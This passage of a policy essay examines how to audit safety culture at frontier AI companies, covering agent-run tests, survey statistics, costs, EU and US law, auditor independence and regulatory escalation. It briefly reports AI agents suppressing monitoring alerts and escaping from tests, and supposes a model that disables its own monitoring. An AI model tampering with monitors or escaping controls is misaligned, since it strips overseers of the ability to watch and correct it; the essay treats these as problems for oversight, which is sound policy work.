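Interviews have the same problem. An NRC draft procedure called for destroying the agency's records of who had attended a focus group. That helps if someone later asks for the list, but it doesn't protect an employee whose story could have come from only three people. If the auditor can find a document that supports the same point, she should cite the document and leave the story out. If she can't, she may have to drop a true and important finding, or ask the employee whether he accepts the risk of being identified.

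### Samples of internal messages

The auditor could read the main discussion channels for the two weeks before each approval to see what people said while making the decision. She should also read the same channels on a few random days to learn what is normal there. For example, a joke about ignoring the safety team means less if people joke about every team.

An auditor should read whole conversations instead of searching for words such as "unsafe". A search will find the most alarming sentences but may miss the replies that resolved the concerns. In interviews, the auditor can ask whether people also used private apps, but she can't normally make them hand over their own phones.

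If the company withholds messages as legal advice, an independent lawyer could check whether that explains the gap in the records. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it (an "adverse inference"). That seems right when the company withholds a decision record that its own policy requires, but it would be harsh when the material is private remarks about a colleague's health.

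### Work done by AI agents

Suppose an agent runs 500 safety tests overnight, another agent summarises the results, and a manager reads the one-page summary. A survey of the testing team would show very little about this work, because no employee ran the tests or read the failures. If three engineers supervise hundreds of agents, their answers will hardly affect the company's average survey score.

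Agents don't have a safety culture in the sense used here, but people decide what agents may do and how closely to check them. For each decision the auditor traces, she should find out who wrote the agents' instructions, which failures the agents were told to ignore, and how often a person read the original results. She could then pick 20 of the 500 tests and compare their logs with the manager's page. If the page leaves out serious failures and nobody had checked it against the logs, the company has trusted its agents without good reason.

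The logs may be incomplete, however. OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company suppressed monitoring alerts. A culture auditor can't reliably detect this kind of tampering, so she needs help from technical evaluators and should say in her report which logs nobody has verified.

### When the evidence disagrees

Suppose 85% of staff say in the survey that they could delay a release, but most of the safety researchers interviewed say they couldn't. Averaging the two results would hide the most useful finding. The auditor should first check whether both results cover the same people and period. If the survey results for safety researchers are also poor, the two results are consistent and the problem is in one department.

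If safety researchers also gave favorable answers in the survey but voiced fears in interviews, the auditor should look for the reason. They may not have trusted the survey's anonymity, or she may have interviewed them during a bad week. Records of past releases can help her judge which account is more accurate. If researchers delayed two releases last year without trouble, their fears may be exaggerated or recent. If they raised doubts four times and managers overruled them each time without explanation, the interviews are more believable.

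How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on the question. Dated records are usually better than memory for establishing what happened, unless someone edited them afterwards. Interviews are better for establishing what people feared, since few people write that in meeting notes. The nuclear inspectors in Shaw's account checked their methods against each other. They watched operations for signs of what focus groups had claimed, and asked the groups to explain what the inspectors had seen.

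Some disagreements will remain, and for these the auditor should report both accounts, say what evidence would settle the matter, and leave the disputed point out of her conclusions. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft but not to choose between the accounts.

### A plan for a company of 3,000 people

All the staffing, response and cost figures in this plan are assumptions about an invented company. The company has 3,000 people, including contractors with company email accounts. The auditors trace three decisions and interview 68 people chosen at random, with more from the departments closest to safety decisions.

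| Department | People | Random interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | 150 | 20 |
| Model training and research | 600 | 16 |
| Security | 120 | 8 |
| Product and engineering | 900 | 12 |
| Policy, legal and communications | 180 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 1,050 | 6 |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **68** |

They also interview 20 people who took part in the three decisions, six executives and board members, and six former employees, bringing the total to 100.

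Twenty interviews are enough to find a fairly common problem in the safety department. If managers had told 15 of its 150 people not to delay a launch, a random sample of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 15. If managers had told only three people, the chance would be about 35%. The person interviewed would still have to be willing to talk about it.

All 3,000 people receive the survey and 60% answer, which is at the lower end of what the NRC expects from an electronic survey. If the 1,800 people who answer are like a random sample of the company, the margin of error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin for the safety department, where 90 people answer, is about 6.6 points.

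But the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 80% of them say that they could delay a release without harming their careers. The result for the whole company depends on the 1,200 who didn't answer:

| Share of non-respondents who would agree | Share of the whole company |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 0% | 48% |

If only 60% of non-respondents agree, the true figure is eight points lower than the survey's, a gap more than five times the margin of error. With a response rate of 30%, as in DNV's second country, the margin of error would still be only about 2.7 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. A report that gives only the margin of error would therefore be badly misleading.

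The random interviews can narrow this range a little. If the response rate is similar in every department, about 27 of the 68 people chosen for interviews will not have answered the survey, and the auditors can ask them the same question. People who avoid surveys may also refuse interviews, so the auditors will probably still miss some of the most distrustful employees.

| Task | Auditor days |
|---|---|
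| Planning and arranging secure access | 20 |
| Tracing three decisions, including agents' logs, at 20 days each | 60 |
| Reading messages, at eight days for each decision | 24 |
| 100 interviews, at three quarters of a day each including notes | 75 |
| Watching 12 meetings, with two auditors for half a day each | 12 |
| Designing, testing and analysing the survey | 25 |
| Comparing the evidence and writing the report | 40 |
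| Correcting facts and presenting the findings | 14 |
| **Total** | **270** |

Six auditors could finish in nine weeks. At $2,500 a day for each auditor, the audit would cost $675,000, which falls between the estimates for the first two levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At eight hours a day it would take 2,160 hours, more than four times the NRC's highest estimate for its culture work at a troubled plant. The NRC needs less time because it starts from an assessment that the company has already paid for. If the government couldn't afford the whole plan, it could trace two decisions instead of three, which would save at least 28 days.

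### How soon to repeat it

Brundage and colleagues suggest reassessing slow-changing matters such as culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident. British nuclear inspectors typically wait 12 to 36 months before measuring change. A nine-week audit every six months would take about a third of the year, and staff would tire of it. A full audit every year or two seems more sensible, with a shorter review of one decision after a major incident or a reorganisation of the safety teams.

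A repeat audit can show whether a company has changed only if the auditors use a similar method. In 2018, British inspectors found that workers at a nuclear site thought managers put the work programme ahead of safety. In late 2020 they returned and found a significant improvement. But the inspectors had more training the second time and used more rigorous methods, and the pandemic reduced the size of some focus groups. The improvement may well have been real, but these differences could explain part of the change in the results. A member of the site's own staff worked on both assessments, which helped the company accept the findings but may have made some workers more careful about what they said.

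## Where could culture audits fit in AI law, and who would carry them out?

An auditor can sample employees from a company's payroll or read its messages only if the company agrees or a law requires it to give access. Neither EU nor Californian law currently gives anyone all the access a full culture audit needs. EU law comes closer, because the EU's code of practice asks AI companies to promote a healthy risk culture and the European Commission can demand documents from them. American state laws depend more on companies' published promises and incident reports.

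### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) assumed that it would apply to only five to 15 companies. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

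In Measure 8.3 the signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure lists seven examples of what that looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
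- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

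An official could quickly check the yearly reminder. The survey is harder to judge, because the measure doesn't specify who should run it, how often, or how many people have to answer. A company could ask three questions worded to get favorable answers, during an uneventful month, and truthfully report good results. The seven items are also only examples, so a company that never surveys its staff hasn't necessarily broken its promise.

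Two other parts of the code would help an auditor more. Under Measure 8.1, someone should be responsible for assuring the board, or another independent body, that the company's risk processes work. The executive who monitors those processes can't also run research or product development. Under Measure 10.1, companies keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and, on request, show them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An auditor could use those records to trace the decisions behind a release. But a company may compile the records after the request arrives, so the auditor should compare them with messages from the time of the decisions.

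Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and to provide an analysis of its root cause later. The code describes this analysis mainly in terms of the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, so a company could complete it without mentioning that an engineer had warned of the problem beforehand.

### What the Commission can demand

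The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request any information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. It could probably use this power to obtain a company's staff survey, including the questions and response rates, along with a sample of internal reports and records of what managers did about them. It would have to explain how the material is relevant to a duty in the Act, since the code is voluntary.

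The European Commission's power to investigate directly mostly covers models. *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that it may ask for every level of access the company's own employees have, including source code and model weights, and may make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This is better technical access than OpenAI has given its embedded assessors, but the regulation applies it to the model and the computers that run it, not to the company's internal messages.

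None of the articles on these powers mentions interviewing staff. The lawyers quoted in JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* appear to read the Act the same way, except where the Commission takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. That exception could matter because, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the AI Office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT is presumably one such system. It is much less clear whether officials checking a product could question researchers about an unreleased model.

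For now, the AI Office could invite a company's staff to talk voluntarily. Before it requests access to a model, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing, safeguards and internal procedures. The Office could use that dialogue to ask who can stop a release and when someone last did, although the company would choose who attended.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so poor results from a culture audit alone would not be enough to justify such measures.

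### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on either the 24th (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or the 29th (Mondaq). The safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

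A late report may mean that managers knew about the incident and delayed reporting it, or that nobody had noticed it. The Commission could tell which by asking when the first employee knew about each incident, whom that employee told, and when the company decided to report it. Dated records should contain all three answers.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the answers. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemptions apply, the Commission may have little right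 to examine the teams whose habits matter most, because the most dangerous work can happen before a model goes on sale.

### American laws, bills and promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes the internal governance practices they use to carry it out. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

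SB 53 doesn't mention safety culture, but it bans false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. Suppose a developer's framework gives a safety committee the power to block a release, and internal messages show that executives released two models before the committee had met. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation without having to define a good culture. But finding such a case would require evidence from inside the company, and SB 53 doesn't create inspectors to gather it.

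New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to examine a board's decisions. Few other American agencies dealing with AI have such staff.

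Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. Such an audit covers culture only if the statute or official guidance includes it in the auditor's scope. Otherwise, an auditor checking a safety framework will mostly read the framework and confirm that its procedures exist, as aviation inspectors do.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to verify how developers manage risk. Neither bill would require anyone to examine culture, but the state could set independence rules for registered auditors and remove any who ignore them from the register.

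U.S. senators introduced two relevant bills in 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report security weaknesses or violations, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. The whistleblower bill would help culture audits more, because employees who fear retaliation tell auditors very little.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies could already ask the auditor to examine culture. But the accord is voluntary, so no court could stop a company from giving the auditor a narrow scope or ignoring the auditor's report.

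### Four ways to write an audit into law

A legislature that wanted culture assessments could choose among four legal forms, and regulators in other industries have used something like each of them. The costs below assume the audit described in the previous section, which takes nine weeks at a company of 3,000 people.

| Legal form | Closest precedent | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
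| Duty to self-assess and report | Canadian nuclear operators | Low for the government; the company pays for a survey and a small team | First results within about a year | Management picks the questions and writes the report |
| Culture part in a required independent audit | Yearly outside assessments under the Davis-Besse plant's licence | Up to $675,000 per company, less if the auditors share interviews and records with the rest of the audit | Slow to start, then regular | It can become a routine that managers learn to pass |
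| Power to order an assessment after a trigger | The US nuclear regulator's response to plants with the worst results | About the same for each assessment, but few companies need one | Two or three months after the trigger | It comes after something has gone wrong |
| Condition of a settlement | Commonwealth Bank's undertaking to Australia's bank supervisor | High, because an outside reviewer may report for years | Slow, because an investigation and negotiations come first | It covers one company, on terms that the company helped to write |

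**Self-assessment** is the easiest of these to introduce. In Europe it would need little more than guidance under Measure 8.3 on who should run the survey, the minimum response rate, and which results companies must send to the AI Office. A complacent company could still rate itself well, but an official could check its questions and response rates every year.

Adding culture to a required audit costs less than running a separate culture audit, because the technical auditors will already have collected test dates and release approvals. But culture could end up with only a couple of pages at the end of a long cybersecurity report. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the auditors to trace at least one disputed decision and interview people they choose at random.

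Good triggers for a mandatory culture audit would be an incident that a company failed to report, a second serious incident with the same cause as the first, or a confirmed case of retaliation. A company can avoid all three by behaving well. A simple count of reported incidents would be a bad trigger. If the tenth report automatically led to a nine-week audit, some companies would avoid filing it, and a company may be able to keep its count low only by looking less hard for incidents.

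A settlement gives the government the most control over the details. If California and OpenAI settled their lawsuit, for example, the company could agree to an outside assessment, a deadline for answering each finding, and a reviewer who reports to the state. The Commission can similarly make a company's promises legally binding under Article 93 if they address a systemic risk. But a negotiating company will offer the measures it finds easiest, and its competitors won't have to adopt them.

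The forms can also be used together. If every developer assessed itself each year, an auditor who arrived after an incident would have results from before it, which the assessors at Davis-Besse lacked.

### Government inspectors

Government inspectors can use legal powers that no private auditor has, and they don't depend on the company for their next contract. They also answer to the public for how they use what they find. But few governments employ people who understand both AI development and organisational behaviour.

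The chairs of the European code's safety chapter have called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also want the Commission to recruit much faster and pay technical experts more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. An inspector on an ordinary civil service salary may be questioning engineers who earn many times as much, and the best inspectors will get offers from the companies they inspect. Barring inspectors from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also put some people off applying.

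Culture audits would need few inspectors. The audit in the previous section takes 270 working days of staff time, so auditing ten developers every year would take 2,700 days. If each inspector works about 200 days a year, that requires 13 to 14 people, or about seven if the regulator audits each developer every second year. An AI regulator could include psychologists in the team, as the Dutch central bank does.

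### Accredited private auditors and embedded assessors

A government could instead accredit private firms and require developers to use them. This would get experienced people to work sooner, but the firms would depend financially on the developers they audit. There are so few frontier developers that a firm might have only four as clients, and losing one would cost it a quarter of its income from this work. That pressure could lead even an honest firm to soften its findings.

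The regulator could weaken this pressure by choosing the auditor and funding the audits through a levy on all developers. Ten audits at $675,000 each would cost $6.75 million a year, a trivial sum for these companies. The regulator could also assign a different firm every few years.

When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate models, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and what contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. Companies can object to an expert if they give reasons. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, members of the EU's separate scientific panel should be independent of AI providers and adequately paid for work that the AI Office requests. These rules are good models for culture auditors. Accenture would find it hard to meet a strict version of them because of its business ties to Anthropic.

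Embedded assessors see how a company behaves before an incident, an advantage that someone visiting for nine weeks can't match. An assessor who has sat with a team since January might remember that in May people stopped mentioning failed tests. But most of the assessors at OpenAI are there to study models, their access depends on the company's consent, and they may grow fond of the people they work beside. They would be more useful as witnesses for a culture auditor than as auditors themselves. To make that possible, a law would have to override any contract that stops them from talking to the auditor.

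### The company's own internal auditors

Most large companies already have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI developer could set one up, partly to meet the European code's requirement for assurance to the board.

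Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model audits check a model's behaviour and the tests of its capabilities. System audits cover matters such as monitoring, access controls and incident response. Governance audits examine who makes decisions and whether oversight works, mostly through interviews, documents and walkthroughs of procedures. Culture would fit best in governance audits. Gomez and colleagues consider these the cheapest and least disruptive level, and expect their findings to stay valid longest because the structures rarely change. That last point is weaker for culture. They mention that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and a team in which half the people are new may treat an old rule quite differently.

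They also warn that a governance audit can miss what is happening in the machines themselves. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and incident procedures in 2017, but hackers still broke in through a weakness it knew about and hadn't fixed. A culture auditor who relied on interviews could miss the same kind of problem.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the department:

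- An in-house team knows the company well and can see secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may feel that the company is marking its own homework. An auditor who used to work in a safety team may also end up examining controls that she designed.
- A mixed ("co-sourced") arrangement keeps an internal head of audit and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. It takes more coordination, because people have to agree on who owns each finding.
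- A fully outsourced service starts quickly and looks independent. However, it exposes the most secrets, and its staff know less about how the company really works.

They consider a permanent internal head of audit who can call on outsiders the most flexible option. This seems right for culture audits too, with an organisational psychologist among the outsiders. A young company can change its arrangement later, as Monzo, a British bank, did when it moved from an outsourced service to a mixed one and then to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

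Internal auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, but they can also produce a quick, limited review in six to eight weeks. They could therefore review a team soon after an incident, while people still remember what they thought at the time.

The head of internal audit reports to the board, which may itself be the source of a company's culture problem. She is unlikely to write that her own directors prefer not to hear bad news, however many outsiders help her. Governments should therefore treat internal audit as a source of evidence and check a sample of its work, as the US nuclear regulator does with assessments that companies commission.

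### Witnesses, secrets and publication

SB 53 protects certain employees who work on safety when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can deal with the problem. Outside auditors aren't on that list, so an employee who answers an auditor's questions frankly may have less protection than one who reports to the attorney general. The last example in Measure 8.3 has the same gap, since it covers only information given to the authorities. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows why this gap matters. Any law that creates a culture audit should name the appointed auditor as someone staff may speak to. It should also cover contractors and employees who don't work on safety.

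Employees who give statements to the European Commission face a less obvious risk. If the Commission sends a company preliminary findings, named outside lawyers and experts working for the company can normally read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not pass these on to the company, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document that would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. Employees should know this before they send in a statement. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended a channel for anonymous reports about AI, and the Commission has run one since November 2025, but anonymous statements are harder for investigators to test.

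Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle for culture audits than for technical audits. An auditor might need to know, for example, whether managers approved a model after it failed a test, and she can usually learn this without seeing how the company trained the model. She can read sensitive messages on the company's premises and take away only her notes.

Publishing audits would allow outside scrutiny but could make people less candid, a trade-off the Dutch central bank also faces. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could publish a short account of each audit within a few months. It would give the scope and methods, response rates, any access the company refused, the main findings and the company's replies. Names, small teams and technical details would appear only in the private version. The published account should not include a grade, because newspapers would use it to rank the companies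 regardless of any caveats from the auditor.

### Is culture too vague to regulate?

Since the early 2000s, Norway's petroleum regulations have required companies to encourage a sound health, safety and environment culture. In their 2017 article "Regulating the intangible", Stian Antonsen, Marie Nilsen and Petter Almklov examine this experience and ask whether it is possible to regulate something so hard to define.

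There are good reasons to doubt a legal requirement for a "sound" culture. A company should be able to find out what the law demands before it gets into trouble, and it can't learn much from the word "sound". Two inspectors may disagree about the same platform, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them. Companies may also respond with posters, slogans and training days because inspectors can see them. If the regulator tries to be more specific by describing good culture in detail, every company will copy the description into its handbook, even if its staff wouldn't take it seriously.

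The European promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" has the same problem. If the Commission fined a company only for an unhealthy culture, the company could reasonably ask how healthy its culture had to be.

The usual reply is that a regulator can require companies to have their culture assessed without prescribing what that culture should be. The law would require a company to admit the auditor, let the auditor choose whom to interview, answer truthfully, avoid pressuring or punishing witnesses, and respond to each finding by a set date. An inspector can check whether the company has met each of these duties. The regulator would base penalties on conduct, such as hiding an incident or sacking a witness, and would use the culture findings mainly to decide where to look for such conduct.

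This reply deals with most of the objection, but the duty to respond could bring the vague standard back, because someone has to decide whether a response is good enough. A regulator that rejects three action plans in a row is in effect telling the company how to run itself. Dutch bankers had a similar worry about culture reviews. A safer rule would let a company disagree with a finding if it gives its reasons in writing. The regulator could then enforce the dates and actions the company itself had promised.

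Leaving culture itself unpunished also has a drawback. A company could admit the auditor, answer questions politely, carry out its plan in full and still be a place where nobody dares to delay a launch. The regulator could watch that company more closely but couldn't fine it until it broke some other rule. For most companies this limit is acceptable, because culture assessments are often wrong about individual cases. It is harder to accept if the first rule the company breaks involves a model that could do enormous damage.

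### A ladder of consequences

A regulator can reduce that danger by having several responses between doing nothing and closing a company down, and by requiring better evidence for the more severe ones. The ladder below combines powers that regulators already have in Europe or in other industries.

| Step | What the regulator does | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private letter | Asks the company to explain a concern | One credible sign, such as a team that has stopped filing reports |
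| 2. Closer look | Requests records and interviews, or orders an assessment | Two independent kinds of evidence that agree, or one of the triggers above |
| 3. Dated plan | Makes the company answer each finding and name the executive responsible | At least one traced decision in which the weakness affected what people did, after the company has had a chance to correct the facts |
| 4. Outside reviewer and public notice | Has someone check the plan regularly at the company's expense | Missed deadlines, or the same finding in a second assessment |
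| 5. Fine | Penalises a breach of a specific duty | Proof of the breach, such as an unreported incident, a false statement or retaliation |
| 6. Restriction | Stops a release or a type of training for a limited time | Technical evidence of a serious danger, and evidence that the company can't be relied on to control it |

The first two steps need little evidence because they do little harm. A letter creates only a few days' work for an innocent company. At the fifth step, culture findings can't establish the breach, but they can affect the size of the fine. A company that missed a reporting deadline because one engineer misread a form deserves a smaller fine than one whose managers told staff to keep quiet.

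Culture matters differently at the sixth step, where evidence about it helps the regulator decide whether a company's promise to be careful is enough. Suppose technical evaluators find a danger, such as a model that can disable its own monitoring. The regulator might trust a company to fix the problem before carrying on if it has a record of stopping when its staff raise doubts, but should not trust one whose managers overruled the same warning three times.

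The Commission could already take several of these steps, though its AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and uses formal powers only if the talks aren't enough. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Regulators shouldn't have to work through the five other steps while a dangerous model is spreading. But this decision rests on a quick first look, so it should depend on what the model can do and on a specific breach, not on an auditor's impression of the people who built it.

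Whoever imposes a restriction should specify in writing the conditions for lifting it, more precisely than the US nuclear regulator did for culture at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator might require the company to fix its monitoring, show that outside evaluators tried an agreed number of times to disable it and failed, and let a reviewer trace the next release decision from the first bad test result to the person who signed the approval.
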